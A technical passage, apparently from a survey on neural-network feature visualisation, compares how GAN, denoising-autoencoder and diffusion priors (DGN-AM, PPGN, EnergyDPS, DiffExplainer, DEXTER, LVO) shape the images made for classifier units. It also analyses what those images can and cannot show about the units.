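DGN-AM needs a new search for every unit. *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) replaced the search with a map from a classifier's activations directly to a generator's code. This method is fast enough to examine thousands of units. It shows how an image would change if one unit's activation changed, which is slightly different from what DGN-AM shows.

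Their generator is StyleGAN-XL, which Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) built to draw all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A mapping network turns 64 random numbers and a class into a style code, w, of 512 numbers. A synthesis network then draws the image from w. The space of style codes is called W.

To train the map, which they call a linking network, Wehrheim and colleagues generated 5,000 images for each of several classes, using only images that the classifier labelled correctly. They ran the images through ResNet-50 and recorded r, the 2,048 activations of its penultimate layer, the last before the class scores. This gave pairs of r and w, and ordinary linear regression then found the matrix A and the constants b for which

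w ≈ Ar + b

To study a unit, the program takes the activations for a generated image, varies that unit between its lowest and highest observed values, and generates an image from each resulting w. One unit changed the size of a mushroom's cap in several classes of fungi. Others changed the length of a dog's snout or its colour. The program also feeds each edited image back into the classifier, and changing a single unit sometimes altered the predicted class.

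Two kinds of measurement support the map. The first compared the two spaces on sets of five random classes. A clustering program separated the classes about equally well in W and in ResNet-50's activations, and the pattern of similarities between images was much the same in both. For the second, Wehrheim and colleagues generated an image from w, computed r, mapped it back to a style code and generated another image. This second image was far closer to the first than a random image was. In the supplement, they report that two non-linear networks did no better than linear regression for ResNet-50 but did better for DenseNet-201, a classifier with a larger penultimate layer.

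These measurements show that the map preserves a good deal of information, but they are easier tests than they look. ResNet-50 learned to separate classes, and StyleGAN-XL receives the class as an input, so the two spaces could agree in a comparison across five classes even if they arranged the images within each class differently. The round-trip test uses a random image as its baseline, which is also easy to beat.

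Some of the similarity between W and a classifier's activations may arise because Sauer and colleagues used classifiers to train StyleGAN-XL. They initialised its description of each class with the average features that an ImageNet classifier computes for that class. Its discriminators took as input the features that the same classifier and one other computed from images, and a classifier's scores also guided the training.

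The linear map can also add content of its own. Suppose that a style code has just two numbers, ear length e and snout length s, and that a classifier has two units, with activations

r₁ = e and r₂ = e + s

Regression recovers the style code perfectly, as e = r₁ and s = r₂ − r₁. If the first unit's activation rises by 1 and the second's stays fixed, the map makes the ears longer by 1 and the snout shorter by 1, because the sum e + s has to stay the same. The snout shrinks in the picture even though the first unit does not respond to snouts. The map has correctly found the image in which only the first unit's activation changes, but not every change in that image is something the unit responds to.

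The opposite error occurs when the classifier ignores a feature. Suppose the layer contained only the first unit, and ear and snout length had equal variances and a correlation of 0.8 across the generated images. The regression would then predict snout length from ear length, so raising the unit by 1 would lengthen the snout by 0.8. The longer snout is irrelevant to the unit, like the bright pixel earlier, but here it comes from the regression. In both cases, drawing ears and snouts of different lengths and running the images through the classifier would show that the first unit responds only to ears.

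The map also loses information because it turns 2,048 activations into 512 numbers. At least 1,536 independent directions of change in the activations leave the image unchanged, so the image may not show important changes in the classifier. Wehrheim and colleagues found that many units jointly represent one feature. ResNet-50 may well work that way, but the map would produce some overlap regardless, because 2,048 units cannot all have independent effects on the image in a 512-dimensional space.

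Wehrheim and colleagues say that training the map on more varied classes would shift the results towards larger-scale features. The picture for a unit therefore depends on the classes chosen for the regression as well as on the classifier and the generator. They have used the method only on generated images, and assume that classifiers also use many of the features a GAN can produce. The method does not yet work for vision transformers, a newer type of network whose activations represent separate regions of the image, because W does not separate regions.

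Gradient search through a GAN is also still in use, for example in the attacks on face classifiers that Peng and colleagues analysed in 2025. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) instead searches the latent space of a diffusion model, to visualise that model's own features. Its search starts from an image already steered towards the feature, whereas DGN-AM starts from a random code. Details in the final image may therefore be left over from the starting image.

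## Setting the strength of the prior with denoising autoencoders

DGN-AM keeps its codes realistic by shrinking and clipping them, but its images for any one unit look much alike. In Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN), Nguyen and colleagues replaced the shrinking and clipping with a prior learned from data. They also gave the prior its own weight, so an experimenter can raise or lower that weight and see how the images change.

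### Two pushes and some noise

As before, p(x) is the probability of an image and p(y|x) that of a label given the image. Together they define

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

To visualise a class c, one wants images that are probable given that label. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y=c) is p(x) · p(y=c|x) divided by p(y=c). The divisor does not depend on the image, so it drops out when one takes the gradient of the logarithm:

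∇log p(x|y=c) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y=c|x)

Langevin sampling draws from a distribution by repeatedly taking a small step up this gradient and adding random noise. Nguyen and colleagues weighted the parts separately because this worked better in practice:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∇log p(x(t)) + ε₂ · ∇log p(y=c|x(t)) + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a natural image of any kind. The ε₂ term moves it towards one that the classifier assigns to class c with more confidence. The last term is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε₃, which is meant to stop the search from settling on one picture.

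From here on, ε₁ is the weight of the prior. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues swaps ε₁ and ε₂, as does the update rule given earlier for searching through a generator.

Earlier methods are special cases with particular settings of (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃). A search with no prior uses (0, 1, 0) and treats all images as equally probable. A penalty on squared pixel values amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on the average image. It uses (λ, 1, 0), so each step multiplies the image by 1 − λ before adding the class gradient. DGN-AM uses the same setting but applies it to the code rather than the image.

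The formula also determines the class score to use, which is log p(y=c|x). Its gradient is the gradient of the class's logit minus a term for the logits of all classes, so features that also suggest an impala add less to the score of a hartebeest image. Earlier researchers had got poor images by maximising the probability itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may have been because the gradient of the probability is proportional to the probability, so it almost vanishes when the search starts from an image with a very low hartebeest probability.

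Separate weights change what the procedure samples. If the steps are small, it draws images in proportion to

[p(x)^ε₁ · p(y=c|x)^ε₂]^(2/ε₃²)

This is proportional to p(x|y=c) only when ε₁ and ε₂ both equal ε₃²/2. Otherwise, the ratio of ε₁ to ε₂ sets how much the prior counts, and a smaller ε₃ concentrates the images around the most probable ones.

### How a denoiser supplies the gradient

The update needs only the gradient of log p(x), which a denoising autoencoder can estimate even though nobody can write down p(x) for natural images. Here R is the autoencoder and no longer a penalty, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise in its training images. The output with the lowest expected squared error is an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is. Denoising therefore shifts an image towards more probable ones.

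Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that for the best possible R, as σ approaches 0,

(R(x) − x)/σ² → ∇log p(x)

To take the prior's step, the program denoises the current image and subtracts the image it started with. PPGN absorbs the σ² into ε₁.

The approximation gets worse as the noise level σ increases. Suppose a single pixel's values are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the true gradient at x is −x. The best denoiser multiplies a noisy value by 1/(1 + σ²), which gives an estimated gradient of −x/(1 + σ²). The estimate is −0.99x for σ = 0.1, but only −0.5x for σ = 1.

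The estimate is exactly right for the noisy pixels, whose variance is 1 + σ², but not for the clean ones. *Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) proves that, at any noise level, an optimal denoiser follows the gradient of the log probability of images with added noise. Changing the noise level therefore changes the prior. In the earlier two-pixel example, the best image for the unit that responds only to the first pixel was (2, 1.6). With a denoiser trained at σ = 1 as the prior, the best image becomes (4, 1.6), and the irrelevant second pixel falls from 80% of the first pixel's brightness to 40%.

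*Image Modeling* (2026) adds that the identity holds exactly only for an optimal denoiser. A real one may be inaccurate on inputs far from its training data, where a search from random noise begins. One remedy is to use a denoiser that handles many noise levels and work from coarse structure to fine detail, as in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (2020). Diffusion models build on the same principle.

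### From pixels to codes

Nguyen and colleagues first applied the formula directly to pixels, in a variant they call PPGN-x. They trained a small convolutional autoencoder to remove noise from ImageNet photographs. The images grew blurry as the search went on, and hundreds of steps changed them only slightly.

They then moved the search to the 4,096-number fc6 codes of a DGN-AM generator. With z for the code, as before, the update is

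z(t+1) = z(t) + ε₁ · (R(z(t)) − z(t)) + ε₂ · ∇log p(y=c|G(z(t))) + N(0, ε₃²)

where the gradient is now with respect to the code and R denoises codes instead of images. In PPGN-h (the paper writes the code as h), R is a separate fully connected network that squeezes the code down to 500 numbers and expands it again. The search moved between pictures faster than in PPGN-x, but the images were about as good and as varied as those of DGN-AM. The team's explanation is that R had learned a poor model of the codes.

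The next variant makes R draw a picture. The generator G turns the code into an image, and the encoder E, the part of AlexNet that computes fc6, turns the image back into a code, so that

R(z) = E(G(z))

In Joint PPGN-h, the team retrained the generator with noise added to the code, the image and an intermediate layer, so that G and E together would work as a denoiser. The images improved and became more varied. The team then removed the training noise and the loss for reconstructing the code, and got the best images of any variant. This variant, Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, differs from the team's version of DGN-AM only in the prior term, so an experimenter who already has G and E can add the learned prior without more training.

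| Method | What the search changes | Source of the prior term | (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | Pixels | None | (0, 1, 0) | Static |
| Gaussian prior | Pixels | Shrinking towards the average image | (λ, 1, 0) | Less static, little global structure |
| PPGN-x | Pixels | Autoencoder for images | (1, 10⁵, 25.6) | Blurred, changes very slowly |
| DGN-AM | Code | Shrinking towards zero | (λ, 1, 0) | Realistic, little variety |
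| PPGN-h | Code | Autoencoder for codes | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵) | Similar to DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Code | G then E, trained with noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, same noise as in training) | More varied, better images |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Code | G then E, trained without noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Best images, slightly slower to change |

The prior can have a substantial effect even when ε₁ is 10⁻⁵, because ε₁ multiplies a difference between two codes while ε₂ multiplies a gradient, and that difference and gradient can differ in size by orders of magnitude. For the same reason, one can't compare the weights in the pixel rows with those in the code rows.

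The variant that worked best has the least theoretical support, because Alain and Bengio's result is about autoencoders trained to remove noise and this one was trained without any. Nguyen and colleagues did find that it tolerates noise, since the generator still produced good images after they added noise of up to 20% of the mean fc6 activation to a photograph's code. That makes E(G(z)) − z a plausible direction towards realistic codes, but not an estimate of a known probability.

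The best variant also doesn't sample in the usual sense. Values in the code average about 10, and adding noise of size 10⁻¹⁷ to such a number has no effect even in double-precision arithmetic. The search still moves from one picture to another, but stops doing so when ε₁ is 0, so the movement must come from the prior step. The proportions of different pictures in the output therefore don't estimate how probable those pictures are.

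### Variety and failures

In Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, PPGN's cardoons vary in composition much as random photographs of the class do, while DGN-AM's are nearly all close-ups. They report measurements of variety for PPGN but not for DGN-AM, so the evidence for this improvement is only visual. PPGN still falls well short of real photographs. Google's Inception classifier recognised the intended class in 59.6% of PPGN's images and 76.1% of photographs. The photographs were also more varied, scoring 0.10 on a measure of similarity within a class, compared with 0.23 for PPGN.

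The generator was trained on ImageNet, but the network under study can be trained on other images. With a classifier for 205 types of scene, PPGN produced realistic images of alleys and hotel rooms, neither of which is an ImageNet class. The results were worse with a captioning network, which gave high scores to unrecognisable images for some captions, so a learned prior does not rule out fooling images.

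PPGN also failed to draw good images of people and giraffes, which were not categories in the generator's training set. The generator may have been unable to draw a giraffe, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the captioning network had no clear representation of one. But the missing categories can't be the whole explanation, since PPGN drew "woman" and "tarmac" reasonably well, and neither is an ImageNet category. Nguyen and colleagues suggest other causes: the gradients from a caption's 10 to 15 words may conflict, the captioning network is easy to fool, and gradients may weaken passing through such a deep stack of networks.

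PPGN's variety is most useful for hidden units. Unit 196 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer was already known as a "face detector". The team ran ten searches of 200 steps each and kept the images in which this unit had a softmax probability of at least 0.97 among the channels at its position. The results included human faces from many angles, dog faces, masks, houses whose windows resemble eye sockets, and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. Evolving AI Lab's *Plug and Play Generative Networks* (2016), a page that accompanies the code, points out a yellow house that doesn't look like a face at all.

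Variety of this kind gives some information about what causes the unit to respond. If it responds strongly to a picture without a face, it does not need a face. Researchers can make the same inference with a weaker prior. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads until the program had to make several different images. Some of these had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture.

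The inference works only for details that vary between images. If every image for the lawn mower unit has grass, we can't tell whether the unit needs it. How often a detail appears is also weak evidence that a unit needs it. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, so a generator trained on it may turn a vaguely face-like code into a dog more readily than into a mask. The unit that fires for the picture of the house doesn't necessarily fire because of the windows.

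### Separate forces, shared generator

In PPGN-x, it is nearly right to credit the ε₁ term to the generator and the ε₂ term to the network under study, because the class gradient reaches the pixels without passing through a generator. In the variants that search codes, the generator affects both terms. It produces the image that E turns back into a code for the prior term, and its Jacobian transforms the class gradient. The network under study can also affect both terms, since it and the encoder are both AlexNet in the main experiments.

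Moving the search from pixels to codes loses a simple way to separate the unit's contribution from the prior's. In a search over pixels, we can record the two kinds of step and add up each kind over the whole search. In the two-pixel example, the unit that responds only to the first pixel has steps that change only that pixel, so the totals would show that all the brightness of the second pixel comes from the prior.

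The search can also run on the code of the two-number generator. The unit's steps then raise the first number, which brightens both pixels, and the prior's steps shrink the code, which dims both. The search ends at the same image, (2, 1.6), but the same bookkeeping now attributes the second pixel to the unit.

Comparing the two pushes at the final image does not help either, because they cancel once the search has converged. In the pixel version, the unit pushes the final image (2, 1.6) by (2, 0) and the prior pushes it by (−2, 0). Neither pushes the second pixel at that point, although the prior moved it to 1.6.

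A real network adds a difficulty because each gradient depends on the current image. If early prior steps turn a vague shape into an animal, later class steps will refine that animal. The total movement of the code is still exactly the sum of the prior steps, class steps and noise, but we can't divide the picture the same way, because the class steps would have been different without the prior.

### Sweeping the prior's strength

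An experimenter can test how much an image depends on the prior term by varying ε₁ and keeping everything else fixed. Nguyen and colleagues did this for the class "planetarium", starting from the code of a real image. With ε₁ at 0, the image changed little during the search. With small values up to 10⁻⁵, the search moved from one planetarium to another. Evolving AI Lab describes the style at 10⁻³ as more abstract. At 10⁻¹, the prior overrode the class gradient, and the search moved through generic images unrelated to planetariums.

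Such a sweep can serve as a diagnostic if ε₂, ε₃, the starting codes and the number of steps stay fixed, and the unit's activation is recorded along with the images. If a detail appears only at high values of ε₁, while the activation falls, the prior term probably supplied it. If a detail disappears as ε₁ rises, as the planetariums did, the search needed the network's gradient to produce or keep it. That is good evidence that the network contributed, though the generator may still have determined what the detail looks like.

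A detail that remains at every setting is harder to interpret. A sweep changes the weight of the prior term but not the generator's range or Jacobian, so it cannot show that a detail is free of the generator's influence. In the two-pixel example, the irrelevant pixel's brightness relative to the first pixel stays the same however weak the prior term is. The irrelevant pixel remains even when ε₁ is 0, because the Jacobian still acts on every step.

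Zhou and colleagues ran a similar sweep with a diffusion model, varying how strongly they pushed the images towards one feature. They used a statistical distance between sets of images to compare 2,000 images made with the push to 2,000 made without it. They used a second set made without the push to estimate how large the distance would be by chance. Stronger pushes moved the images steadily further from the prior's own output. This confirms that the feature influenced the set as a whole, but we can't tell from a single distance which details changed.

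Random starting points can also mislead. In a sweep for *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, a low steering strength seemed to produce a house-like structure for one channel. But the same structure appeared for unrelated channels with the same random seed, so it did not come from that channel. Repeating a sweep with the same seeds for a few unrelated units would expose such patterns.

The settings do not carry over between networks. For a new network under study, Evolving AI Lab advises trying different values of all three weights and keeping those that give the best images. If ε₁ is chosen separately for two networks by how good their images look, a difference between the images may come from the settings and not from what the networks learned. Running the whole sweep on both networks, and comparing images at similar activations as well as at equal ε₁, makes it easier to notice when the settings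 are responsible.

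## Using diffusion models and text prompts as the prior

PPGN's encoder and generator were both trained on ImageNet, and the method generated poor images of people and giraffes. Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, was trained on a vast collection of captioned web images and can generate a much wider range of subjects. It has three parts. A text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions, turns the prompt into vectors. A denoising network, guided by these vectors, removes noise from a latent image, which is a compressed version of the picture. The decoder of a variational autoencoder then turns the latent image into pixels.

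### Four places for the unit's signal

A unit's gradient can travel back from the pixels to any of these parts, so the experimenter must choose which to change. Zhou and colleagues use the gradient to adjust each denoising step. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, adjust the starting noise and the text vectors together. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* changes the latent image directly. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, and Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, change only the prompt.

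| Where the signal enters | What the search changes | What it leaves to the generator | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising steps | Each partly denoised image | Everything the pushes do not outweigh | Zhou and colleagues |
| Starting noise and text vectors | The inputs to the whole denoising process | Every denoising step and the decoder | Augustin and colleagues |
| Latent image | The compressed picture itself | The decoder, and whatever remains of the starting image | *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* |
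| Prompt | Words, or vectors that take the place of words | Everything the prompt does not specify, such as layout and background | Pennisi and colleagues, Carnemolla and colleagues |

### Pushing at every denoising step

Zhou and colleagues start from a statistical question. Suppose we want a set of images whose average activation is at least m, but which otherwise differs as little as possible from natural images. If the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference, the best set has a density proportional to

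p(x) · exp(βa(x))

where β is larger for a higher m. This is PPGN's combination of a prior and a unit, with the activation in place of a class's log probability.

Their sampler, EnergyDPS, draws from this distribution approximately. At each step, the denoiser takes the noisy image xᵢ and estimates the clean image, x̂₀. The network under study computes the unit's activation for that estimate, because it would respond unpredictably to an image full of noise. The program then takes an ordinary denoising step to x′ᵢ₋₁ and adds a push with step size ζᵢ:

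xᵢ₋₁ = x′ᵢ₋₁ + ζᵢβ · ∂a(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ

Exact sampling would need a different correction, which depends on an unknown ratio of densities at each noise level. One could train a network to estimate this ratio, but every feature and every value of β would need a new network. Zhou and colleagues accept the approximation so they can visualise thousands of features without further training.

The derivative is with respect to the noisy image, so the unit's gradient passes back through the denoiser, which filters it much as a GAN generator's Jacobian does. In the two-pixel example with the best possible denoiser, following the gradient of the unit that responds only to the first pixel also brightens the second. The second pixel gets 80% of the first pixel's increase when the noise has a standard deviation of 10, 59% when it is 1, and 2% when it is 0.1. The generator therefore adds most in the early steps,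 when the overall layout takes shape.

Exact sampling would not remove the irrelevant pixel either. With β = 2, the ideal distribution is centred on (2, 1.6), the image the earlier search found. Among samples whose first pixel is 2, the second pixel has a standard deviation of 0.6, so someone who looked at many samples together with their activations could notice that the second pixel makes no difference to the activation.

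Zhou and colleagues applied EnergyDPS to features of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose image network, using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The features came from a transcoder, a close relative of a sparse autoencoder. For 100 random features, they compared EnergyDPS with the pixel-based method of Fel and colleagues and the prompt-based method from *Diffexplainer*, after tuning all three to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models saw the images in sets of four, without the method's name, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The human average was about 2.9 for EnergyDPS and about 2 for each of the others. All four people scored EnergyDPS highest, although one scored it only slightly above the pixel-based method (2.90 to 2.77).

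Matching the activations makes this a fair comparison of how readable the images are. The comparison can't show whether people saw the right concepts, because nobody has correct labels for these features. A generator that tends to produce images with a clear subject would raise the scores even when the feature responds to something less obvious.

### Searching the starting noise and the text vectors

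Some samplers add no new noise during sampling, so the starting noise and the text vectors determine the picture. Augustin and colleagues treat such a sampler as one long function, like the generator in a GAN search, and backpropagate through all its steps. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program recomputes them as needed.

Besides the starting noise, the search adjusts the text vectors. At each step, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt's vectors C and once with those of an empty prompt, ∅. It then exaggerates the difference:

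ε̂ = ε(C) + w · (ε(C) − ε(∅))

Here w sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. Augustin and colleagues optimise a separate C and ∅ for every step, which gives the search more freedom than any written prompt would. They found that the diffusion model was a strong safeguard against adversarial patterns, but they got more meaningful changes by also averaging the objective over noisy random crops of the image, so the older weak priors are still useful with a powerful generator.

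To visualise a neuron in a classifier's last hidden layer, one method first uses a vision-language model to list the objects in the training photographs that excite the neuron most. Stable Diffusion draws each object separately, and the search for a prompt starts from the object whose pictures give the highest average activation. The starting prompt is therefore already a guess at what the neuron responds to. For a lawn mower neuron, a useful first test would be to compare its activation on pictures of mowers and pictures of grass, though Stable Diffusion would probably put the mower on grass.

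Four neurons in one ImageNet classifier seemed to respond to water. Each responded strongly to the images made for it but not to those made for the other three. The classifier's own activations therefore confirm that it distinguishes between kinds of water.

The method can also start from a real photograph. The program finds starting noise and text vectors that reproduce the photograph, then raises or lowers a neuron's activation while a penalty keeps the main object nearly unchanged. For a neuron associated with fiddler crabs, raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" also changed dramatically, though the crab changed little. This is better evidence about sand than a new picture of a crab on a beach, but the generator may have altered other parts of the background too.

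Augustin and colleagues also searched for images on which two classifiers disagree, by maximising the difference between their probabilities for a class. One of the classifiers labels an image by comparing it with CLIP's encoding of each class name. In the generated images, this classifier labelled a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon", and the words "space bar" against a background of outer space as the keyboard key. The researchers then found real images that caused the same errors, so the errors did not come from the generator.

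### From starting noise to a learned prompt

In DiffExplainer, Pennisi and colleagues pick the starting noise at random and search only over the prompt. The prompt contains both ordinary words and soft tokens, which are vectors that the search can change freely and that need not match any word. In each round, the program generates a picture, runs it through the network under study and adjusts the soft tokens. An ordinary diffusion model may need hundreds of steps to make one picture, so they use a latent consistency model, which needs fewer than ten.

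The program draws new starting noise in every round. With fixed noise, the tokens fitted that particular noise and could no longer produce varied pictures. The search therefore maximises an average over starting noise z:

t* = argmax over t of E_z[a(G(z, t))]

where t is the prompt. As with PPGN, variety rules out only the details that change between pictures. Stable Diffusion may add the others whenever it receives those tokens.

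The objective contains no penalty for unrealistic images, so realism depends entirely on the generator. Pennisi and colleagues argue that searching among text vectors can reveal biases that the GAN search of 2016 hides, because that search can only produce images from its generator's training distribution. For CaffeNet's "bee" output, DiffExplainer produced flowers without bees, while the GAN search produced bees. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled.

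If a picture of flowers alone gets a high "bee" score, the classifier can give that score without a bee in the picture, whichever generator made it. The explanation for the difference between the generators is less convincing. The GAN-trained generator learned from ImageNet, which contains plenty of flowers, so it could presumably draw them. The two searches may instead have reached different maxima, with the text space making it easy to move from "bee" to "flower". A flower image also doesn't show that the classifier gives flowers a higher "bee" score than bees.

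The experimenter can also steer the result through the fixed words in the prompt. A prompt that starts with "A texture of" produces textures that excite the unit, and one that starts with "A shape of" produces shapes. This is useful for investigating which texture matters most, but the images can't show whether texture matters more than shape, because the experimenter has already chosen between them.

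One hundred computer science students rated how closely generated images resembled highlighted regions of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images scored 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for images made by changing a photograph's pixels to increase a feature's activation. Pennisi and colleagues also report that results depend on the random seed and that some searches get stuck and give unclear images.

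### DEXTER, step by step

Nobody can read a soft token. Carnemolla and colleagues replaced soft tokens in the image prompt with real words, so that the search would give a description as well as a picture. For a class output, DEXTER works as follows:

1. The program sets up a sentence that begins "a picture of a" and has six blanks, joined by "with" and "and".
2. It places a trainable vector of 768 numbers, the soft prompt, in front of the sentence. The search changes nothing else.
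3. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary for each blank.
4. The program picks a word for each blank at random according to those probabilities. It uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which still allows a gradient to pass back through the choice.
5. A fixed matrix translates the words from BERT's vocabulary into CLIP's. Words without an equivalent become zeros, and the search learns to avoid them.
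6. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed sentence in four denoising steps.
7. The classifier processes the picture, and the loss is minus the log of its probability for the target class. For a hidden neuron, the loss is minus the activation.
8. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the whole chain to the soft prompt, and the next round begins.

In early trials, the gradient that reached the soft prompt was so small that the search was slow or failed. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second loss. For each blank, the program records the average activation loss of every word it has tried. The second loss is −log s, where s is BERT's current probability for the word with the best average so far. This gives the soft prompt a short gradient path that bypasses the diffusion model and the classifier. Averaging makes a word less likely to be chosen because of one lucky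 picture.

The team drew 100 pictures from each final prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target class. With six blanks, the average over 30 classes was 12 without this auxiliary loss and 75 with it. Much of the classifier's influence therefore seems to come from scoring words that BERT has already proposed. If BERT never proposes a word, the classifier cannot score it, even if the corresponding picture would strongly excite the unit.

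Every pretrained component between the unit and the final explanation brings assumptions from its own training:

| Component | What it does | What it can add or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Proposes words | Favours words that commonly fit such a sentence |
| CLIP's text encoder | Turns words into vectors | Adds associations from picture captions |
| Stable Diffusion's denoiser | Draws the latent image | Adds the usual setting and appearance of whatever the words name |
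| Adapter for fast sampling | Cuts the process to four steps | Approximates the full model, possibly with less variety or detail |
| Decoder | Turns the latent image into pixels | Supplies fine texture |
| Safety filter | Discards pictures it flags as inappropriate | Removes content that may excite the unit |
| GPT-4o mini | Captions the pictures, then writes a report from the captions | May describe what it expects of the class, whose name it receives |

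The last component matters only to readers of DEXTER's written reports. Carnemolla and colleagues checked some of the other influences, for example by starting the search from misleading words.

### What the ratings of DEXTER measure

Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare generated images with real photographs. A highlighted region in each photograph showed where a feature of the classifier was active. Participants chose the kind of similarity they saw, such as shape, colour, texture or context, or answered that there was none. Each explanation received about ten answers.

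Participants reported more similarity of meaning or context for DEXTER, and more similarity of shape, colour and texture for DiffExplainer. DEXTER also received fewer "none" answers. The overall difference between the methods was statistically significant (p = 0.032).

One would expect this pattern, because words name objects and settings, while soft tokens can specify a colour or texture that has no name. The same features looked more conceptual through one method and more perceptual through the other, so the study does not settle which kind of property the classifier uses. Similarly, the highlighted regions show where a feature is active but not what it responds to there.

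DEXTER also scored higher than DiffExplainer on CLIP-IQA, an automatic measure of image quality (0.94 against 0.89). CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to measure whether an image is closer to the phrase "Good photo." or "Bad photo." The 2016 GAN search scored 0.74, and an older method with hand-written penalties scored 0.82.

This score doesn't use the network under study, so an attractive picture that barely activates the unit can score well. CLIP is also not an independent measure, because both diffusion methods use its text encoder to generate images. DEXTER reached 0.96 on a second version of the score, which adds the class name to the two phrases. This version can penalise an image that accurately shows what the network responds to. Carnemolla and colleagues found that none of the five most important features for "dog sled" in one classifier showed a sled, and a picture without a sled is unlikely to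 count as a good photo of one.

### What a prompt cannot express

Zhou and colleagues object that any prompt-based method can only choose among the sets of pictures that prompts produce. If a feature responds to something that no prompt describes, the resulting pictures must either activate it less or be further from natural images than necessary. They prove that this extra distance is at least the KL divergence between the ideal set and the closest set that a prompt can produce with the required activation.

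Their most striking example is a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15, with DiffExplainer at 16.5. This is only one feature, but over the 100 random features DiffExplainer averaged 15.3, close to EnergyDPS at 16.2. DiffExplainer's soft tokens can evidently excite most of these features, so the limit on activation seems to come from restricting the search to real words.

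This freedom makes DiffExplainer's images harder to interpret. They scored about 2 out of 4 in the blinded ratings, and Carnemolla and colleagues describe them as often abstract or pattern-like. This is probably because soft tokens can move far from the encodings of real text, just as a GAN search can move far from the codes used in training. Prompts made of real words keep the images ordinary, but those images may not excite the unit.

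A text prompt can also change what a picture seems to be about while barely changing the activation. Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS with both a feature's activation and a score for how well the picture matched a fixed caption. Across the four pictures they made, the caption score rose from about 4 to 41 and the subject changed visibly, but the activation stayed between 16 and 18.

### Visualising a diffusion model's own features

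A diffusion model can also be the network under study. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* introduces latent visualization by optimization (LVO), a method for finding images that activate features in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The features come from a sparse autoencoder trained on one of the model's layers.

A feature can do different things at different points in the denoising process, which has 1,000 possible time-steps. LVO first runs the model on its training set and finds up to three time-steps at which the feature is most often among the most active. It then makes a separate visualisation for each time-step.

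The search begins with an image made by steering. While the model generates a picture, the program adds the feature's direction, d, to the activations F of the layer:

F ← F + λd

The strength λ is a chosen constant times the highest activation recorded for the feature. The program encodes the steered picture as a latent image z, then changes z by gradient ascent for 100 steps. Two penalties keep the values of z within the range the decoder was trained on.

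The denoiser expects a certain amount of noise at each time-step, so LVO adds fresh noise ε on every pass:

z_noise = √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here ᾱ is the share of the signal's variance that remains at that time-step. This keeps the input consistent with the model's training, but it improved some images and made others worse, so the paper reports the better-looking version for each feature, another choice made by eye.

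The steered starting image was essential. When the search started from random noise, it collapsed into high-frequency noise for all 12 units tested, which were six raw channels and six sparse autoencoder features. Nothing in LVO's search forces the image to look natural, because the decoder produces the picture only at the end. Most of the pressure towards a natural image therefore has to come from the starting image.

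Starting from that image is a problem because the feature under study has already shaped it. The search is meant to find what excites the feature most, but steering shows what the model draws when the feature is strong. If a feature causes the model to draw flowers, the starting image may contain hints of flowers, and the search may stop at flowers even if something else would excite the feature more. This may have happened with feature 27. Steering at twice the strength the paper settled on produced a clear picture of flowers, and the optimised images also show flower patterns.

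At two of feature 10331's peaks, the images showed a human figure, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4. At the third, time-step 121, the search barely left its starting point. The images were plain and resembled the starting image, and the activation was only 1.8, so they provide almost no evidence of what excites the feature.

The starting point cannot fully explain other images. The steered images for feature 9984 had no consistent diagonal, but the optimised ones showed strokes running from top left to bottom right at every peak. The optimised images produced activations between 7 and 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use. The training images that activated the feature had different subjects but shared this diagonal composition. Likewise, steering feature 10331 mostly gave uniform grey-blue pictures, so the human figures in its optimised images must have emerged during the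 search.

The paper compares starting from an image steered by the feature itself with only one alternative, starting from random noise. The benefit could therefore come from starting with any plausible image, or from starting with one that already shows some of what the feature responds to. Running the same search from images steered by unrelated features would distinguish these explanations. If the search for feature 9984 still produced diagonal strokes, they could not have come from an image steered by that feature.

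## Choosing a generator: what it can draw and how it is related to the network

Different generators can produce different images for the same unit. CaffeNet's "bee" output gave bees in the 2016 GAN search and flowers with Stable Diffusion. Before choosing a generator, an experimenter should check whether it can draw what the unit might respond to most strongly, whether it shares training data or weights with the network under study, and which changes to an image its latent space makes easy.

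### What the generator leaves out

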